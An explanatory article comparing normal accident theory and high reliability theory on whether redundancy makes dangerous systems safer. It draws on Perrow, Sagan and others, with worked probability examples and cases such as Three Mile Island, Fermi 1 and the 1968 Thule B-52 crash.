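# Normal accident theory and high reliability theory on whether redundancy makes dangerous systems safer

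## What redundancy is and why it is disputed

Organisations that run dangerous technology usually give a critical task to more than one part, person or unit, so that the task still gets done if one of them fails. Engineers call this redundancy, and two schools of organisational research disagree about whether it makes such systems safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan argue that backups add complexity, fail together and make people careless. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s and found that redundancy was central to how those organisations avoided disaster.

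Normal accident theory, which Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. For example, a leaking pipe may drip onto the wiring of an unrelated gauge, leading the crew to act on a false reading. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little time, slack or choice of response. A chemical reaction that can run away in seconds is tightly coupled, unlike an office with a week's backlog of forms. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* quotes Perrow's verdict on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Sagan extended the theory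 to the control of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

The Berkeley group's work gave rise to high reliability theory, the view that some organisations run hazardous technology with very few failures by following practices that an outsider can identify. Researchers call these high reliability organisations. Sagan listed the practices that his opponents credit, and Understanding Society reproduces his list. It includes redundancy, leaders who put safety first, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

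### Kinds of redundancy

Norman Fuqua's textbook on reliability engineering, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, defines redundancy as "the existence of more than one means for accomplishing a given task", whereas in ordinary English the word implies that something is superfluous. A system that is redundant in Fuqua's sense fails only if every one of the means fails. Engineers can apply the idea at any scale. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about backups, gives examples ranging from a spare capacitor on a circuit board to the American missile programmes of the 1950s, in which the Air Force counted whole missiles as backups for one another.

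Redundancy can take the form of duplication, where identical units can do the same task, or overlap, where units with different designs or methods can do it. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, make this distinction for military planners, calling duplication "true redundancy" and overlap "mission overlap". Their example of duplication is a communications network that sends one message along several parallel paths, any of which is sufficient. Their example of overlap is the American nuclear triad of bombers, submarine missiles and land-based missiles. Planners gave each of the three its own technology and doctrine, and meant each to be able to inflict massive damage on the Soviet Union without the other two.

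Extra units make a system redundant only if it can work without them. The United States entered the Second World War with five armoured divisions and eventually had 16, but an army that uses the output of all 16 has gained force without gaining a spare. Blanken and Lepore call this "expanded capacity". Spares can turn into capacity without anyone deciding that they should. If a hospital installs a second generator and then adds equipment until it needs both, it no longer has a backup.

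Redundant systems also differ in what the backup does while nothing is wrong. The engines of an airliner all run at once, and a Boeing 747 can fly relatively safely on one of its four. An emergency generator sits idle until the mains fail. A NASA design document distinguishes static (or masking) redundancy, in which replicas run all the time and hide a fault as soon as it occurs, from dynamic redundancy, in which the system must first detect a fault and then correct it. An idle backup can fail without anyone noticing. Downer recounts that in 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised the rudder control of the Boeing 737 for this weakness. The control relied mainly on one of its two slides, and the reserve slide could fail undetected and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster for long periods.

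Backup people, unlike backup machines, can change how they work because they know of one another. An inspector who knows that a colleague has already checked the same bolts may look less hard, or harder in the hope of finding what the colleague missed. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on duplicate government agencies had treated the agencies' behaviour as fixed, which left out competition and the temptation to let others do the work. In Ting's model, a political superior chooses how many agents to put on a task, and the agents, who may have different goals, then choose how much effort to make. Adding an agent can change what the existing agents do, which the simple formulas for engines and valves do not account for.

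### The basic calculation

Suppose a part fails once in 100 uses, and a second part that can do the same job fails equally often. If the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure does not change the chance that the other fails, both fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). With a third such part, all three fail together once in a million uses. The engineer Eberhardt Rechtin, whose chapter McCormack excerpts in *Rechtin on Ultraquality*, called this algebra "deceptively simple" and specified that the failures must be independent.

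When two parts do not fail independently, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If each part fails once in 100 uses, and the second fails in one out of every ten cases in which the first does, the pair fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail once in 10,000. Real backups can share a cause of failure. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747.

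Multiplying failure probabilities matters to regulators as well as designers, because it lets regulators accept claims that no test could establish directly. This is Downer's main point about aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration asks that a safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. A laboratory can estimate a failure rate of one in 32,000 hours by running a few dozen units for some months. If two independent parts each fail at that rate, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The billion-hour figure comes from multiplying the two rates, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the parts fail independently.

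The calculation also depends on somebody noticing that a part has failed. Suppose the second of those two parts sits idle as a backup, it fails as often idle as it would at work, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. A failed backup then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so at any given moment there is about a 1.6% chance that the backup has already failed. The pair now fails about once in two million hours, some 500 times as often as the target allows, although the parts are as reliable as before and their failures are still independent.

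### From unreliable machines to duplicate agencies

The theory began with computers made of vacuum tubes, which failed often. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be more reliable than its parts. His first method was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them gave. With three machines that each err independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong when at least two are wrong, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The majority therefore errs 2.8% of the time if each machine errs 10% of the time, and about 0.03% of the time if each errs 1% of the time.

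These figures assume a perfect device for counting the votes. If the counter errs with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³), which is at least ε however good the three machines are. Once ε reaches one in six, repeated voting only moves the probability of error towards one half. If the errors of the three machines might be linked, von Neumann could guarantee only that the probability of error was no greater than ε + 3*p*, a limit higher than the error probability of a single machine.

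To escape the limit that the last counter sets, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and read the bundle as a "yes" if at least 93% of its lines were active and as a "no" if at most 7% were. This works, but the bundles must be large. For a computer with 2,500 tubes, each acting every five microseconds and each wrong once in 200 operations, he calculated that eight hours between errors would require bundles of about 14,000 lines. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He judged the technique impractical for the components of his day. He also called it "unrealistic" to assume, as he had, that every component has the same fixed chance of error, whatever its history and surroundings.

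Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, applied the argument to government in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed using other features of the aircraft, and Landau credited the airliner's design as "a very redundant system", which made it adaptable as well as reliable. Administrative reformers treated duplicate government offices as waste to be cut, but Landau thought this was a false saving. In a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation reduced to the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no means of detecting error. A minister who hears from one agency has nothing to compare its report with. If two agencies disagree, at least one of them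 is wrong, and a third can help to show which.

Jonathan Bendor wrote a book on the subject, *Parallel Systems: Redundancy in Government* (1985), but Landau's side has remained the minority. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, describes the dominant academic position as reducing redundancy as far as possible. The US government at that time had 82 programmes to ensure teacher quality and more than 100 for surface transport. Defenders of redundancy reply with the engineers' calculation. Food stamps and the earned income tax credit both relieve poverty, for example, so if one fails the other may still reach the poor. This assumes that the two programmes fail independently, which is doubtful because both depend on Congress for money.

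Doran's explanation of the duplication is a reason to be careful about citing government as an example of redundancy at work. He traces it to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each of which gains by creating and protecting its own programmes, and he thinks Congress seldom considers the merits of redundancy. In military procurement, the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile in the 1950s, the Thor and the Jupiter, which one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore attribute this to the services' wish to expand. Duplicates that arise in this way might still serve as backups, but nobody designed them so that one would work when the other failed.

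### How the checks combine

What backups achieve depends as much on the rule for combining several judgements into one decision as on the number of backups. For example, suppose two inspectors independently examine each spacecraft launch. Each misses 10% of the launches that would end in an accident and wrongly objects to 5% of the others.

If either inspector can stop a launch, a bad launch goes ahead only when both miss the fault, which happens 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. A good launch goes ahead only when both clear it, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the inspectors stop 9.75% of good launches. If both must object to stop a launch, more bad launches go ahead and fewer good ones are stopped. Both inspectors see the fault in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of bad launches, and the other 19% go ahead. Both wrongly object to only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of good launches.

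| Arrangement | Bad launches that go ahead | Good launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 10% | 5% |
| Two inspectors, either may stop | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two inspectors, both must agree to stop | 19% | 0.25% |
| Three inspectors, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Under the last of the two-inspector rules, adding a second inspector nearly doubles the share of bad launches that fly. The inspectors are as able as before, but each now guards against the other's false alarms rather than the other's oversights, as under the first rule. Von Neumann's majority vote, with a third inspector as able and independent as the others, improves on a single inspector in both columns, though it lets through more bad launches than the rule under which any inspector can stop a launch.

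The people who run the programme experience the two errors differently, which percentages don't show. If 20 launches in every 1,000 are bad, the rule that lets either inspector stop a launch allows a bad one to fly once in 5,000 launches, but it also holds back about 96 good launches in every 1,000. Managers see each of those delays and deal with the consequences, but they don't see the accidents that the rule prevents.

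Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, brought this distinction into the study of organisations. He expanded Landau's general work on redundancy and performance into a theory that covers both kinds of error, which statisticians call type I and type II, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. His later book, *Acceptable Risks*, examines agencies whose political superiors want both errors kept low at once. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must prevent major accidents without holding up important new drugs.

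### Reliability and safety

The two columns of the table correspond roughly to reliability, which is performing the intended function without failure, and safety, which is the absence of unacceptable harm. People often confuse the two. A rocket that never leaves the pad is useless as a launcher, but it can't harm anyone in flight. A pump that delivers exactly the flow its designers specified is reliable, but it will burst the pipe if they specified too much pressure. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both schools confuse reliability with safety.

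The charge applies to redundancy because the basic calculation covers only reliability, the chance that at least one part will do its job. More backups mean more safety when that job is to prevent harm, such as by cooling a reactor or stopping a bad launch. For other jobs, more backups can make a system less safe. A second channel for sending launch orders to a nuclear missile makes a genuine order more likely to get through, but it also gives a false order another route to the missile.

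## Perrow's argument that backups add complexity

The basic calculation treats a backup as another chance to do the job and assumes that adding it leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Perrow objected that a backup is also another thing that can go wrong, and that its faults can spread to parts unrelated to its job. His objection depends on his distinction between two kinds of accident.

### Component failures and system accidents

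In a component failure accident, something breaks or someone makes a mistake, and the people in charge can understand what follows even if they can't stop it. Perrow gives the example of a dam in *Normal Accidents*. If part of the dam gives way, a flood may be inevitable, but the cause is clear.

In a system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident, several failures interact in unplanned ways, and for some critical time the operators can't work out what is happening. Each failure may be trivial and have its own backup. Extracts from the 1999 edition of Perrow's book, posted as *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), describe how the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped through, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and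 exploded. The crew then sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. They had no way of knowing that the tank and the engine room, which nobody had designed to interact, were now affecting each other.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, whether or not they happen often. He wrote, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He charted industries and organisations by how complex their interactions are and how tightly coupled they are.

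| | Linear (planned, visible) interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport, airways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research and development firms, welfare agencies |

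Perrow's warning applies mainly to the top right cell. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but most of the resulting problems can wait. The cells differ in degree, because planned and visible interactions predominate in every system, including a nuclear plant. A system can also move on the chart. Perrow thought better organisation and new technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

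An industry's place on the chart does not determine what kind of accident it will have. Chemical plants are in the most dangerous cell, but Perrow classed the dioxin release from a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, as a component failure accident.

### How a backup can cause an accident

Perrow argues that a backup makes a system more complex because it adds parts. A second pump needs pipes, valves and a power supply, as well as a sensor to detect that the first pump has stopped and a switch to start the second. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 20 parts form 190, so duplicating every part of a ten-part system roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might affect each other, even without the sensor and switch. Most of these pairs never affect each other, but Perrow's argument depends on the few that do so in ways the designers did not anticipate.

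Perrow drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied failures in which one cause disables several components. Hagen concluded that the potential for such failures was "the result of adding complexity to system designs", and Perrow pointed out that designers often add the complexity to prevent them. *Normal Accidents* also gives an example from the American space programme. A short circuit in a testing device, included for safety, had drained a Ranger probe's power supplies by the time the probe reached the moon. The engineer who described the case warned that the more redundancy a design has, the greater the chance that some safety device will act when it shouldn't. The publisher's summary of the book adds the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

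An unplanned interaction is harder to deal with if the operators can't see it. They know most of a large plant only through gauges and warning lights, which sometimes fail too. Perrow thought that people facing contradictory readings settle on a familiar explanation and blame faulty instruments for the readings that don't fit, which is often a reasonable guess. Downer reports that Perrow made a similar point about the space shuttle, whose many backups made its workings mysterious even to its designers.

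Tight coupling then takes away the time operators need to find out what is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators that carried heat away from the reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some rival designs. Perrow doubted that better organisation could solve the problem. Tight coupling requires operators to obey orders or the manual instantly, but complexity requires that they be free to depart from both, and he could not see how one organisation could meet both requirements at once.

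If Perrow is right, a backup can cause an accident that would not have happened without it. This could be true even if backups prevent more accidents than they cause, and comparing the two requires accident statistics. Sagan later extended the argument to three ways redundancy can backfire, two of which concern how people behave when they know a backup exists.

### Fermi 1

The Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, which was cooled by liquid sodium, partly melted in 1966 because of a part its designers had added for safety. Metal flow guides beneath the core steered the incoming sodium upwards. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the guides were also meant to spread out the falling fuel if the core ever melted, so that it was less likely to gather into a mass that could sustain a chain reaction. A thin liner of zirconium, which has a high melting point, protected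 the guides from the heat.

On 5 October 1966, as the operators were raising the power, a piece of the zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi* page, two fuel subassemblies started to melt, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. There was no abnormal release to the environment, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2022) writes that the zirconium blocked 97% of the flow and that the reactor was at about 30% power.

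The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* explains that the liner was there in case the reactor lost all coolant flow, and that engineers later decided this could not happen, so they left the liner out when they repaired the reactor. The plant also gained a new safety part, a set of flow guards at the inlets of all the subassemblies in the high-pressure region of the core, according to a letter from the government's reactor safety committee that the NRC publishes.

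Fermi 1 is good evidence that a safety feature can create the danger it is meant to reduce. It is weaker evidence about redundancy, because the liner was not a backup for another part. It caused one kind of accident while protecting against a different kind. The operators also had more time than Perrow's theory suggests. In June and August workers had measured sodium temperatures up to nearly 50% above normal at the outlets of some fuel assemblies, and Touran says the staff suspected a blockage and were investigating it when the fuel melted. They misjudged the danger of raising the power, but the radiation monitors, another safeguard, warned them in time to prevent a worse accident.

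### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is closer to the kind that Perrow had in mind. His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces its probable start to a faulty valve that let water into equipment for purifying the plant's water. A relief valve then opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but it actually showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed the light to help operators after the same valve failed earlier, but during the accident it misled them.

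The emergency pumps, which inject water into the reactor at high pressure, came on as they should. The operators then reduced the flow because their instruments showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant. They feared it would fill completely, which can damage the plant. They had no gauge for the depth of water over the core. Even after the accident, an official of Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, was reluctant to recommend one because it would add to other problems. With the flow reduced, the water no longer covered the core, and the fuel overheated.

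Another backup was available for cooling the reactor, but it leaked so badly that a supervisor did not trust it and chose to vent radioactive gas. The plant also lacked an extra emergency cooling system that the rules required in newer reactors, but Perrow thought it would probably have made no difference. This is plausible, since the operators had already turned down an emergency system that worked.

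The official investigators agreed about much of this but disagreed about who was to blame. As Perrow quotes it, the President's Commission called the "inappropriate actions" of the operators and their supervisors the major cause, though it said that poor design, training and procedures had contributed. The Essex Corporation, which investigated for the NRC, attributed the operators' errors to the equipment, the way it presented information, and the procedures and training. Both findings fit Perrow's point that operators may be unable to see what is happening, but neither lists having too many backups as a cause of the accident.

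Perrow's stronger claim, that nobody could have anticipated the accident, is harder to accept. The same type of valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, it stuck open and the operators turned down the emergency pumps, as the operators in Pennsylvania did 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9% of capacity, and its operators found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox investigated and proposed warning every plant with the same equipment, but his memo was still circulating inside the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had separately described the danger in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977.

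Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and no operator could remember them all. He added that when Babcock and Wilcox finally told plants to keep the pumps running, the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company had to revise them. These points explain why people missed the warnings and why the remedy was not simple. But two engineers had identified the danger in advance, and a company that handled their memos faster might have prevented the accident.

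### The problem of managing backups

Many backups need a manager, a device or person that detects a failure and responds to it. When an airliner loses an engine, an electronic manager cuts off the fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the lost thrust. Downer argues that such a manager is as critical to safety as the parts it manages, but that it can't have a backup of its own in the same way. If there were two managers, something would have to decide between them when they disagreed, and that device would need a backup too. The chain has to end at a part that has no backup. Downer quotes an admission in a 1993 report to the Federal Aviation Administration that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly".

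The effect of a faulty switch between a main unit and its backup depends on how the switch fails. Suppose the two units each fail once in 100 uses and the switch fails once in 1,000. If a faulty switch leaves the backup off when the main unit fails, the system fails about once in 9,100 uses, compared with once in 10,000 with a perfect switch. If a faulty switch cuts off both units, the system fails about once in 900 uses. If that second kind of switch failed once in 100 uses, as often as the units do, the pair would be slightly less reliable than a single unit with no switch.

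Downer's examples show how the computers and people that manage redundancy can go wrong. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched upwards after leaving Perth, in Australia, because of a faulty accelerometer. The instrument had a backup, but the designers had assumed that it would put out zero volts if it failed. Instead it put out a high voltage, which the computer misinterpreted. In 1989 one of the two engines of a British Midland 737 failed, and the pilots shut down the working one. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, in England. The vibration gauges indicated the mistake, but pilots had come to regard such gauges as unreliable.

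Engineers try to limit the problem by making the managing device simpler, and therefore more reliable, than the things it manages, although Downer notes that these devices tend to become complicated too. Von Neumann's bundles of wires avoid the regress, but they require an impractical number of parts. The regress therefore limits how reliable redundancy can make a system. Redundancy can still help, because two mediocre units connected by a good switch can be far more reliable than either unit alone.

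### What Perrow thought redundancy could do

Perrow favoured keeping backups in dangerous systems. In a passage that Downer quotes, he wrote that "two engines are better than one" and "four better than two". In his article on Three Mile Island, he said that backups help to prevent accidents and that most faults do no harm because there are many redundancies. But he complained that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls".

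Perrow even thought that tightly coupled systems have a special need for planned redundancy. When something breaks in a loosely coupled organisation, people can often improvise a substitute. A factory that runs out of one component can switch to another job while it waits. A tightly coupled plant allows little time for this, so its designers have to plan substitutes in advance and build them in. People can still improvise occasionally. At Three Mile Island, according to *Normal Accidents*, the staff kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate without it.

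Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, lists redundancy among the things sacrificed for efficiency in complex, tightly coupled systems. On this reading, some dangerous systems have too few backups, and adding them would help up to a point. But Perrow denied that any number of backups could make such systems safe enough if an accident could kill thousands of people. For those systems, he preferred a different technology, such as decentralised, loosely coupled energy sources instead of nuclear plants.

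### Hopkins's objections

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), objected that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts poorly and is wrong in some crucial respects. If he is right that the theory covers few accidents, the case for backups becomes stronger, because most accidents would then be component failures, the kind that a spare part or a second inspector can best prevent.

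Perrow had already conceded in the book that system accidents are "uncommon, even rare", though three years earlier he had called them "infrequent, but far from rare". He thought their rarity was little comfort when a single one could be a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to worry about nuclear plants and nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for the many hazardous systems whose worst accident would kill a few people. In those systems, preventing common accidents matters more.

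The complaint about definitions is harder to answer, and Perrow's own writing supports it. In 1981 he used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" interchangeably, although his 1984 chart depends on the distinction between them. The chart puts marine transport among the systems with linear interactions, but the Dauntless Colocotronis is one of his main illustrations of complex interactions. He also wrote that commercial pressure on the captain of the Torrey Canyon, a tanker that ran aground off the south-west coast of England, had moved the system towards the complex and tightly coupled cell. Perrow could reply that he had always described complexity and coupling as matters of degree, and that even a linear system has a few complex interactions. But if a system can change cells during a voyage, someone who already knows that an accident happened can easily choose a cell that fits it.

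Hopkins also objected to attempts to widen the theory with ideas about power and group interests, which in his view replaced it with a different theory. Perrow welcomed these additions. In the 1999 edition he praised Sagan for showing how groups within an organisation can frustrate its commitment to safety, and said that he should have put more stress on the confusion and unclear goals in risky systems. With these additions the theory can explain many more accidents, but it relies more on how organisations behave and less on the complexity that backups add. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) reports that other theories, including high reliability theory, have since displaced Perrow's in safety science, but still finds the idea of a normal accident useful.

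## Sagan's three ways in which redundancy can backfire

Sagan tested Perrow's theory on a system where the theory seemed likely to fail. In *The Limits of Safety*, he studied the American nuclear weapons of the Cold War, none of which had caused an accidental nuclear explosion or been used without authority. The armed forces had generous budgets, strict discipline, constant training and many backups, all of which high reliability theorists credit with preventing accidents. If such features could make any dangerous system safe, they should have made this one safe.

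Political leaders also set an unusually demanding task. In the book's closing passage, which appears in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that they required the weapons always to work, even after a nuclear attack on the United States, and never to have a serious accident or go off without permission. A backup can help meet one of these requirements while making the other harder to meet, as a second channel for launch orders does.

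Because the catastrophe never happened, Sagan looked for near misses, and he found the safety record was worse than the public knew. He still thought the military had achieved "more success than we should have reasonably expected", and he attributed the problems to the inherent limits of organisations rather than incompetence. Near misses don't clearly support either school, because in each one some safeguards failed while others, or luck, prevented disaster.

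### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's main case about redundancy concerns Thule Air Base in north-western Greenland, where a radar station would have given the first alert of a Soviet missile attack. If the station's link to the United States went dead, commanders could not tell whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the station or equipment had failed. From 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, kept a B-52 circling within sight of the base. According to Air Force Times' *The last flight of Hobo 28* (2017), the crew would find out which had happened if the link failed. The aircraft carried nuclear bombs because it belonged to a force that Strategic Air Command kept in the air to protect it from a surprise attack on its bases.

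This backup was useful at least once. On the night of 24 November 1961, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Strategic Air Command's headquarters lost all contact with the air defence command and the warning radars. The lines, some of them commercial telephone circuits, were supposed to be independent, but they all failed together. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. Headquarters then radioed a B-52 near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and could report back. The backup worked because it used a different route from the failed lines.

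In 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending the airborne alert, partly because the radars were fully operational. A compromise left four bombers in the air each day, and Strategic Air Command, without telling civilian officials, assigned one of them to watch Thule. The National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”* also describes the monitoring as secret.

USAF Nuclear Safety's *Project Crested Ice* (1970) gives the Air Force's own account of what followed. On 21 January 1968, about five hours into a 24-hour flight, the crew of the monitoring aircraft were cold, and the pilot in the copilot's seat turned on a source of very hot air. The heat set fire to foam cushions that he had stowed over a vent before take-off. The navigator searched the lower deck twice before he found the fire behind a metal box, and emptied both extinguishers without putting it out. The power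 then failed, and the crew bailed out. Six of the seven survived. The regular copilot, who had been resting, had no ejection seat because a spare pilot, on board to make sure that the crew got enough rest, had taken his place. He died escaping through a lower hatch.

The empty bomber hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. More than 700 American and Danish specialists worked on the clean-up, with help from about 1,200 others, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). The clean-up lasted until September and cost $9.4 million, and officials estimated that it removed 90% of the plutonium. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* records that the United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash.

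The accident fits Perrow's description well, since nobody had designed the heating system to interact with the cushions. It could also have been much worse. Two of the pilots landed by parachute inside the base, so the burning aircraft had passed almost directly over it. If the bomber had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost the radar and its monitor at the same moment, as they would in a Soviet attack. A nuclear explosion would have made the accident look even more like an attack. A 1959 Sandia Laboratory study, summarised by the National Security Archive, had warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

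The danger may have been smaller than this suggests. The pilot had reported the fire by radio and asked to land at Thule, so commanders would have had some reason to suspect an accident. The Air Force maintained that the bombs' design ruled out a nuclear explosion. Thule is strong evidence that a backup can create a new way for disaster to happen, but much of the danger came from giving the job to an armed bomber, since an unarmed aircraft could have watched the base without any risk of scattering plutonium.

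### Common-cause failure

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and he used the question to make a general argument about backups. His argument begins with common-cause failure, which he calls "common-mode error", in which one cause makes several supposedly separate backups fail.

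His illustration, which Farnam Street reproduces, concerns aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose that each of *n* engines fails on a given flight with probability *p*, that the engines fail independently apart from the destructive failures, and that the aircraft can fly on any one of them. The aircraft is lost if at least one engine fails destructively, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.4*p*)ⁿ. It is also lost if all the engines simply stop, which has probability (0.6*p*)ⁿ. These two outcomes cannot both happen on the same flight, so the chance of an accident is their sum:

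1 − (1 − 0.4*p*)ⁿ + (0.6*p*)ⁿ

The table uses a *p* of 0.1, which is far too high for a real jet engine but makes the pattern easy to see. The other columns use the same reasoning with a smaller share of destructive failures.

| Engines | No failures destructive | 1% destructive | 40% destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.18% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.40% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.41% | 15.1% |

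Under Sagan's assumption, a second engine makes an aircraft only slightly safer, and three engines make it more dangerous than one. If 1% of failures are destructive, three engines are safest, and a fourth adds slightly more risk than it removes.

More reliable engines weaken the case for a third. If each engine has a chance *p* of failing on a flight, and a small share *c* of failures is destructive, a third engine adds about *c* × *p* to the chance of an accident because it too can explode. It removes about *p*², the chance that the other two both stop, so it makes the aircraft safer only if *c* is smaller than *p*. When engines fail once in 100,000 flights, a third engine helps only if fewer than about one failure in 100,000 is destructive. Sagan reports that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines, although many other long-range aircraft had three or more.

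Boeing could estimate these probabilities because engines fail often enough to count. Sagan thought managers of more complex systems seldom know when to stop adding backups, because they cannot predict the probabilities of very rare events. This uncertainty also limits his own argument, since without those probabilities no one can tell whether the next backup will help or do harm.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Yellman used the service record of airliner engines to distinguish cascading failures, in which one unit's failure causes another's, as when an engine explodes, from failures with a common external cause, such as the volcanic ash that stopped all four engines of the British Airways 747. Adding engines can increase the total risk, because each one is another place where a cascade can start, but it does not make an ash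 cloud more likely. External causes limit the benefit of a backup but do not make it harmful, so examples of them do not show that redundancy backfires.

At a nuclear site, Sagan's equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. If one recruit in 100 would do so, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one traitor, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed but pointed out that a traitor does less damage in a larger force. If one of five guards changes sides during a fight with three attackers, the other four are in serious trouble, but 19 loyal guards would probably still win. A larger force can also require that nobody is alone with critical equipment. American rules for handling nuclear weapons require two people to be present, and the Russian guard forces require three.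 Unlike an exploding engine, a traitor need not disable every backup, and more guards can help contain the damage.

### Social loafing

Social loafing, which Sagan calls "social shirking", is reduced effort by people who know that others share their task. Sagan illustrated it with a model, described by Bunn, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack and each is effective with probability *e*, a force of *n* guards is effective with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Two guards are each 60% effective, so together they stop 1 − 0.4² = 84% of attacks. Three stop slightly fewer, and six stop none because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

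Bunn replied that the collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, which also takes off 15% at each step, the force never collapses in this way. Bunn also tried a multiplier of 0.95, and a model in which guards become more effective in groups. A lone guard in that model is 10% effective, and each added guard multiplies effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten, after which it slowly declines. The table applies the same formula to each case.

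| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Grow, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Bunn thought multiplying was more plausible because sites around the world employ many guards, and their managers evidently do not expect six guards to be useless. The managers could be wrong in the way Sagan feared, but it is hard to believe that a sixth guard would make the other five do nothing.

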